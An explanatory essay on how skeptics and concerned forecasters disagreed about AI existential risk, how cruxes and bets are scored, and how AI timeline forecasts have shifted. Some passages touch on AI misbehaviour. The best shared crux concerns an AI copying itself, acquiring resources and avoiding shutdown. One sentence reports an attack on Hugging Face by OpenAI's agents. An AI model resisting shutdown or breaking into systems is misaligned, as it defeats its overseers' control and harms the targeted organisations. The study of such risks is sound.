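The Institute's collaboration on AI risk ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account of it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the December 2025 issue of the journal Risk Analysis. The opponents couldn't run an experiment to test whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so they exchanged arguments and forecasts.

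The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. All 11 had taken part in the tournament, put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent, and stood out for their good explanations and willingness to cooperate. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The Institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

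Before the discussion, the Institute asked the skeptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be humanity's most important century. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The two groups then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's views and look for questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in when a forum discussion turned combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

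| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range before | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median fell by a fifth, but the discussion doesn't seem to have caused most of the change. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments or the public were taking the risk more seriously, a change that began after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had come to think an AI takeover without an existential catastrophe was somewhat more likely, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo.

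The skeptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Members of both groups would have moved much further if they had treated the other group as being as likely to be right as themselves and split the difference. However, the most worried skeptic finished at 2 percent, close to the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4 percent.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that participants hadn't engaged seriously or had misunderstood each other. The hours they spent are evidence against this, as are their answers to a final survey that asked everyone for the best arguments on each side.

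The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned group listed the same three points when summarizing the skeptics. The skeptics also correctly reported the concerned group's arguments about fast progress in AI, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial pressure on companies to be careless.

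The concerned group's summary of the skeptics left out one of their arguments, though, which was that 2100 is too soon to expect AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. Two members of the concerned group did mention doubts about very fast economic growth. Timing later turned out to be one of the main disagreements between the groups. The skeptics were much more likely than the concerned group to name the need for caution about unlikely but extreme dangers as one of the best reasons for concern. The concerned group may have given that reason less often because its members didn't think the danger was unlikely.

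Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, but the researchers didn't directly ask everyone whether they felt understood. A stricter test would be to mix skeptics' arguments with imitations written by the concerned group and see whether the skeptics could tell them apart.

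Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, discussed the project in a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thought the evidence was strong enough to reject poor engagement as the explanation for the disagreement, and he saw no sign that the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours. The study can't rule that out, because nobody spent that long, but simple ignorance of the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain why these 22 people disagreed.

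### When AI becomes dangerous

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events would soon show who was right. But learning the answer to even one of the best questions the participants found about the years to 2030 would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

There was more support for the third explanation, that they expected different things in the long run. The groups' median answers to some of the long-range questions were:

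| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills over 60 percent of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Severe harm here means that AI causes extinction, misaligned AI halves the population, or problems with AI reduce human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The two groups nearly agree on how likely such harm is over a thousand years, but the concerned group thinks most of the danger comes before 2100, while the skeptics spread it more evenly over the whole period.

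The skeptics think AI will very probably outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, yet their median date for AI displacing humans is three and a half centuries later. Some of them said that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that people would still have to do a long tail of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute has only a preliminary explanation for the gap and wants more research on it.

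Spreading the same danger over a longer period doesn't fully explain the skeptics' low estimate for this century. If they spread their 30 percent evenly over a thousand years, the chance of severe harm by 2100 would be:

*1 − 0.7^0.077 ≈ 2.7 percent*

(The exponent is the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 divided by 1,000.) This probability is more than twenty times their 0.12 percent estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100. So they must think that most severe harm would stop short of existential catastrophe, that the danger is lower this century than later, or both. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats group medians as if they belonged to one person.

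The two groups' agreement about the next thousand years may also be partly an illusion. People who have no idea what the world will be like in the year 3000 may say 30 or 40 percent because they can't justify anything close to 0 or 100. Their answers can match even if they share no beliefs about AI. Many participants in both groups said they had little confidence in their long-range forecasts.

### Different views of the world

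The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI, including which historical precedents matter and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. Karger thinks the study supports both this explanation and the one about long-term expectations.

The earlier tournament's results partly support this. Experts gave every extinction risk, including nuclear war and disease, a higher probability than superforecasters did, though the difference was much larger for AI. According to Karger, people who were more worried about one risk also tended to be more worried about others. The disagreement may be about how fragile civilization is, or how well governments respond to danger.

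But "worldview" can become a label for whatever disagreement the other explanations don't account for. To test properly whether worldviews explain it, researchers would have to measure people's general outlook first, then see whether it predicted their views on a subject they hadn't discussed. The Institute has suggested repeating the project on a different topic and studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts.

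The report also discusses personality as a possible factor. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which might mean that they were more conscientious. But most of them were superforecasters who were used to long forecasting projects, which could also explain why they met more deadlines. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

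### What 22 people can show

The Institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the 250-fold difference between their starting estimates doesn't show how far apart experts usually are. The choice also made agreement less likely. The skeptics had already spent up to four months in a tournament that rewarded people for persuading them, and had still put the risk below 1 percent. Anyone persuaded to go above that level was no longer eligible. The concerned group knew the subject well, and many of its members worked on AI safety, so they had probably already heard most of the skeptics' objections. People who haven't made up their minds might change their estimates much more.

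In a group of 11 people, the median is the sixth-highest estimate, so one or two people can change it. The project also had no comparison group. To separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news, the Institute could have asked similar people who did not take part for their estimates in April and again in June.

The skeptics also had extra reading and question-and-answer sessions on the case for concern, while the concerned group had no matching program on the case against it. The concerned group's median member spent less than half as long on the project. A fairer design would give both sides the same amount of each other's material. The skeptics barely changed their estimates despite the extra preparation, which makes it harder to attribute those low estimates to unfamiliarity with the arguments.

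The wording of the questions caused problems too. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI taking permanent control wouldn't count if it left several billion people alive in a working economy. One reader commented on the Institute's summary that they shared most of the concerned group's views, but thought human extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome. Someone with that view could seem much more skeptical about the danger from AI than they were if the question was about extinction.

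The same reader asked what it means for AI to "displace" humans as the main force in the world. The word might cover a future in which people follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully serve their interests, or one in which people gradually turn themselves into artificial minds. If the two groups imagined different futures, part of the 405-year gap between their dates comes from understanding the word differently. The Institute could test this by describing several specific futures and asking both groups whether each one counts as displacement.

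### What the discussion achieved

The collaboration didn't produce agreement, but it made some popular explanations of the disagreement less plausible. The skeptics had read the arguments for concern and summarized them well, and they still gave a median of 0.12 percent, so unfamiliarity with those arguments doesn't easily explain their doubt. It is equally hard to attribute the other group's concern to never having met a capable skeptic. These results matter because people in this dispute often assume that their opponents are ignorant or biased.

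Many skeptics also said during the discussion that they were concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and one said that even a 1 percent risk was high. Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity will die, because both are "too damn high". In surveys before and after the earlier tournament, both superforecasters and experts had given AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. They already agreed on this priority before the discussion, though their probabilities alone would not have shown it.

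Karger's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, thought the results gave both groups reason to take many of the same precautions, though more urgently for one than the other. Safety research and better oversight, for example, could be useful whether the danger comes soon or late. But a difference in urgency can still lead to very different policies. If people will remain in charge until 2450, pausing AI development today could delay its benefits for little gain in safety, and much of today's safety research may be useless for machines that nobody will build for centuries. If AI takes over in 2045, waiting for better evidence could leave too little time to act on it.

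## Cruxes, bets and scored forecasts

The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute. A good crux gives people who disagree about 2100 something they can check in a few years. Bets and scored forecasts also make people commit to a view before anyone knows the answer.

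### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization in California, taught a procedure for finding cruxes, which Duncan Sabien described in *Double Crux* (2017). A double crux is a question that two people answer differently, and either of them would change their mind about the original dispute if they changed their answer to it.

1. They state the dispute precisely. By 2035, will trucks with nobody in the cab cover more than half the miles that heavy trucks drive on American highways? Leah says 80 percent and Omar says 10.
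2. Each separately lists the beliefs that seem to support their answer. Omar writes that the trucks can't cope with snow and that crashes will make them too expensive to insure.
3. Each tests the list by imagining that a belief is false. If the trucks could cope with snow, Omar would still say 10 percent, so snow isn't a crux. If insurers charged less for a driverless truck than for one with a driver, he would change his mind.
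4. They compare lists. Leah expects companies to buy the trucks because they will be cheap to run, and she would give up her forecast if insurance wiped out the savings. The cost of insurance is therefore a double crux.
5. They look for the answer. If insurers have too little data to set a reliable price, Leah and Omar repeat the procedure on a narrower question, such as how often the trucks crash.

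The third step matters most, because people often list the arguments they would use in a debate instead of their actual reasons. But some beliefs have no crux. Suppose someone starts at even odds and has ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together they make her 98.3 percent sure, and losing any one of them would still leave her 97.5 percent sure.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

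Most answers would change people's minds only partly, so the Institute uses two measures, which Rosenberg and colleagues define in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Value of information is how far the answer would shift one person's belief, on average. Value of discrimination is how far it would change the difference between two people's beliefs.

In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a concerned participant puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent. She gives some earlier event, which could be a breakthrough in alignment, a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. These numbers are consistent, because their weighted average is her present estimate:

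*0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25*

Her expected change is therefore zero, so a useful measure has to count the size of each change and ignore its direction. One standard formula, which reproduces the Institute's percentages, uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

Entropy is 1 at a probability of 50 percent and 0 when someone is certain. If U is the catastrophe and C is the earlier event, the value of information is the entropy the person expects to lose:

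*VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U if C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U if not C))]*

For the concerned participant, this is 0.811 − (0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878), or about 0.042 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.811 bits of her uncertainty, so the crux is about 5 percent as informative.

The Institute's matching skeptic starts at 1 percent and would move to 3.37 percent if his crux happened and 0.41 percent if it didn't. Both changes are under three percentage points, but his crux is worth about 9 percent of an oracle because he has less uncertainty to remove. At least half the participants in each group had a question in this range or better.

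Value of discrimination compares the present gap between two people with the gap they should expect after the answer:

*VOD = gap now − [P(C) × gap if C + P(not C) × gap if not C]*

The two people may disagree about P(C), so a simple version uses the average of their estimates. The table shows an invented example.

| | Concerned person | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the event happens | 40% | 20% | |
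| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24.0 |
| If the event happens | 31% | 3.4% | 27.6 |
| If it doesn't | 21% | 0.4% | 20.6 |

With an average P(C) of 30 percent, the expected gap is 0.3 × 27.6 + 0.7 × 20.6, or 22.7 points. That is 1.3 points, or about 5 percent, less than the present gap. If the event happens, though, the gap will widen to 27.6 points.

The expected reduction comes from their disagreement about how likely the event is. If both gave it the same probability, and the concerned person would remain more worried whatever happened, the expected gap would equal the present one. So to bring two people together, a question usually has to matter to them and be one they would bet on differently.

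### The best cruxes the two groups found

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5 percent, from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. Skeptics unmoved by theoretical arguments said they would take a real demonstration seriously, and concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

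Otherwise, the two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. The concerned group's were about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. If researchers made great progress on alignment, many concerned participants would worry less, but the skeptics would have little reason to change their already low estimates. The near-term economic effects of AI and most advances in its abilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them.

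Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Institute thinks participants are more likely to treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than to simply follow their friends.

The Institute points out that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less, so a 5 percent reduction is less disappointing than it sounds. Several cruxes together might reduce the disagreement more. Nobody knows by how much, because the participants didn't estimate how the questions were related, and two questions whose answers usually go together reduce disagreement less than two independent ones.

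Most of the questions won't have answers until 2030. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents bears on the best shared crux because it is the kind of real event the skeptics asked for, but breaking into a company is only part of what the question requires. The Institute would have to ask the 22 participants for new estimates to find out whether the attack changed anyone's mind. This would also test the method's assumption that people can predict how they will react to an event.

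### Whether a forecaster can name its own cruxes

Language models are bad at predicting their own cruxes. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus many times each. They asked the models in advance which factual questions would divide the forecasts, then compared their answers with the questions on which the forecasts disagreed.

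One predicted crux for a game between Iowa State and Kentucky was whether free throws would decide it. The forecasts actually differed over points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

Reber and colleagues grouped questions that meant the same thing and calculated what percentage of groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. For the basketball games, 13.4 percent did, compared with 39.2 percent when they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 percent, so the models did worse than chance in both cases. Asking for more specific cruxes didn't increase the overlap. Taking the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many.

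The Metaculus result is partly unfair because the models predicted the cruxes from the question alone, while the forecasts drew on web searches. In the basketball test, the model had the same scouting reports. But most of the models were small, and the comparison counted every crux equally, so the models may have missed mainly unimportant ones.

The study didn't test people, but it suggests checking any crux a person names against what they argue about when they explain several of their forecasts.

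AI cannot yet do this work reliably either. Reber and colleagues describe CruxBench, a test that scores a model's proposed crux by how much the answer moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for a method that picked a moment at random. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Institute tested AI about a year earlier, the AI did much worse on conditional questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?". Both of the Institute's measures depend on answers to such questions.

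### The bet on five metals

The most famous bet about the future was over natural resources. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected population growth to cause famine and shortages. The economist Julian Simon thought people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper, and let his opponents choose the materials and the date.

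Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of September 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. Simon's possible loss was unlimited, while theirs couldn't exceed $1,000.

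The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07, which means the metals had lost about 58 percent of their real value.

Simon would probably have lost the bet in a different decade. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists repeated the calculation for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won in more than 60 percent of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. Simon was lucky that the bet started in 1980, near the end of a boom in raw materials. A recession soon reduced demand, and in 1985 an international agreement propping up tin prices collapsed.

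One decade of prices was therefore weak evidence about who understood resources better. Suppose the metals had a 60 percent chance of getting cheaper under Simon's theory and a 40 percent chance under Ehrlich's. Simon's win then had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should have raised an undecided observer's confidence in his theory from 50 to 60 percent.

Metal prices were also a poor proxy for what the two men disagreed about. Ehrlich feared hunger and damage to the environment, and both can get worse while metals get cheaper. Metal prices can also rise because people are richer and want more metal. In the 1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of farmland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy.

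### Bets on AI

Bets on AI have the same problems. By early 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky had publicly given at least a 16 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, had given it 8 percent. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a Google DeepMind system reached that standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42.

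Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so its occurrence favored Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of at least 2, though both had thought it unlikely. Christiano had also given AI a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem, which the Google system failed to solve. If they had compared only their odds on that problem, the result would have slightly favored Christiano.

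Another bet runs until the end of 2027. Gary Marcus listed ten things he thought AI wouldn't be able to do by then, including writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, making a Nobel-caliber discovery and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity chosen by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

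At these odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks AI has a better than 91 percent chance of doing eight of the tasks. He may have accepted the odds for the publicity or to help a charity, so they are only a rough guide to how confident he is. The result could also depend on a judge's opinion of a screenplay.

### Why a bet on catastrophe needs payment in advance

Ordinary bets on human extinction and payments for accurate forecasts of it both fail because nobody could collect if it happened. The skeptic in a bet therefore has to pay first. The worried person spends the money now and pays back a larger sum if extinction hasn't happened by an agreed date.

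The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in 2017, and it is still open. Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030.

These terms were better for Yudkowsky than the even odds they resemble, because he also got a 13-year loan. Suppose he could otherwise have borrowed at 2 percent above inflation, so that a $100 debt would have grown to about $129. He would then break even if humanity's chance of surviving were 129/200, or about 65 percent, so he should take the bet if he puts the risk of catastrophe above about 35 percent. If he could borrow only at 5.5 percent above inflation, the bet would be worth taking even if he expected no catastrophe.

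For a smaller risk, the bet is hard to tell from a loan. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance should agree to repay only about 11 percent more than an ordinary lender would ask. A small difference in interest rates, or a suspicion that she won't repay, could easily affect the terms more than her view of AI does.

### Scoring questions that resolve too late

Reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people in the Institute's 2022 tournament for predicting another group's forecasts, avoids the need to wait. One simple score is the squared difference between the median a participant predicts for the group and the group's actual median:

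*score = (predicted median − actual median)²*

Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting another group's forecast, so organizers can calculate the scores as soon as the forecasts are in, even for a question about 2100. If a participant expects the other group to be careful and well informed, a good way to predict its answer is to work out what the evidence supports. In a 2021 test on questions with known answers, Ezra Karger and his colleagues found that people working under reciprocal scoring did about as well as people rewarded for accuracy.

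Reciprocal scoring has a weakness: it doesn't penalize errors that everyone shares. Someone who predicted the superforecasters' median of 2.3 percent for an Olympiad gold by July 2025 would have had a perfect score, although that median turned out to be badly wrong. A participant who believes the risk of extinction is 10 percent but expects the other group to say 1 percent also scores better by predicting 1 percent.

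### How forecasts from 2025 turned out

Forecasts about the next year or two are easier to score, and most recent ones underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

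AI Forecast Ledger seems to show the opposite, since only one of its five settled predictions, the Olympiad medal, came true. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the most prominent predictions, which people notice partly because they are extreme. Company leaders can miss their deadlines while most other forecasters expect too little progress. Todd isn't a neutral judge either, since his own forecasts were among those he scored and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

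*AI 2027* has been graded in the most detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026, after more data came in.

Some individual predictions were much more accurate than others. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the way from 72 to 85. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

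Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and some of their choices affected the grade. Averaging individual predictions rather than categories gives 75 percent for 2025 instead of about 65. Progress in the length of coding tasks AI can do was at 104 percent of the speed in the model they had meant to show, but only 66 percent of the speed in the graph they published, which contained a mistake. They disclosed both figures.

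### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, then earlier. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the project's December 2025 model put the Automated Coder in May 2031, about four years later than its old model did. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's own median was late 2029.

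By April 2026 his median was mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. New measurements had led him to think that the length of task AI can do was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also impressed him, and he had decided that an Automated Coder would need to manage tasks that take a person one year, not three. At a doubling time of four months, lowering that requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The lower requirement is a judgment about what the job involves, so someone who trusted the same measurements could reasonably reject it.

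METR's November report had a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models hadn't caused this.

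Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs of their model that matched the acceleration METR attributed to AI, and got a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves less weight because such a fast acceleration had less than a 4 percent chance under the model. A result that unlikely suggests the model itself may be wrong, and keeping only the runs that fit doesn't correct its other assumptions. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

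Other readers of the same report reacted differently. Zvi changed his views only slightly because he had already expected a large acceleration. He says that METR's own team had not expected one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam relied instead on OpenAI's figures. According to those figures, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

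Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. A good double crux would be the length of real research tasks that Anthropic's internal models can finish, measured the way OpenAI measures it. Outsiders can't look this up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

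Forecasts from the wider public have moved earlier too. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) has the Metaculus median for AGI moving from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026. Its figures need some caution because it misreports the date from an AI Impacts survey, but Metaculus's own list of questions showed a similar date, October 2032, in late July. A forecast that keeps moving in the same direction may have been responding too slowly to new evidence.

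### Whether the two sides are closer

Some gaps between forecast dates have narrowed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower progress in AI than the experts did. On the Institute's 2026 panel, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The panels had different members and questions, so the change doesn't show that anyone was persuaded. Both 2026 medians are still about two decades later than the AI Futures Project's date.

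The views of Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo, two well-known opponents, are now closer than their reputations suggest. Erdil, who built the GATE growth model, has long been skeptical of a sudden takeoff. When the podcast host Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, the episode's first chapter was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". In a conversation with Kokotajlo in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. An intelligence explosion isn't the same thing as AGI, but a 20 percent chance of one within about two years is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI in the 2050s, so Erdil seems to have changed his view considerably.

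If Kokotajlo's figure is only slightly above 50 percent, his odds are about four times Erdil's, whereas the concerned group's odds of an existential catastrophe in 2023 were 333 times the skeptical group's. The comparison is loose because Kokotajlo and Erdil were forecasting how fast AI will improve, not whether it will destroy humanity. The 2023 participants didn't regard most advances in AI's abilities as strong cruxes about catastrophe, so people could come to agree on when those advances will happen and still disagree about the risk.

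Kokotajlo and Erdil should know by the start of 2029 which of them was closer. The likelihood ratio will be at least 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favor if the explosion happens, and at least 1.6 in Erdil's if it doesn't.
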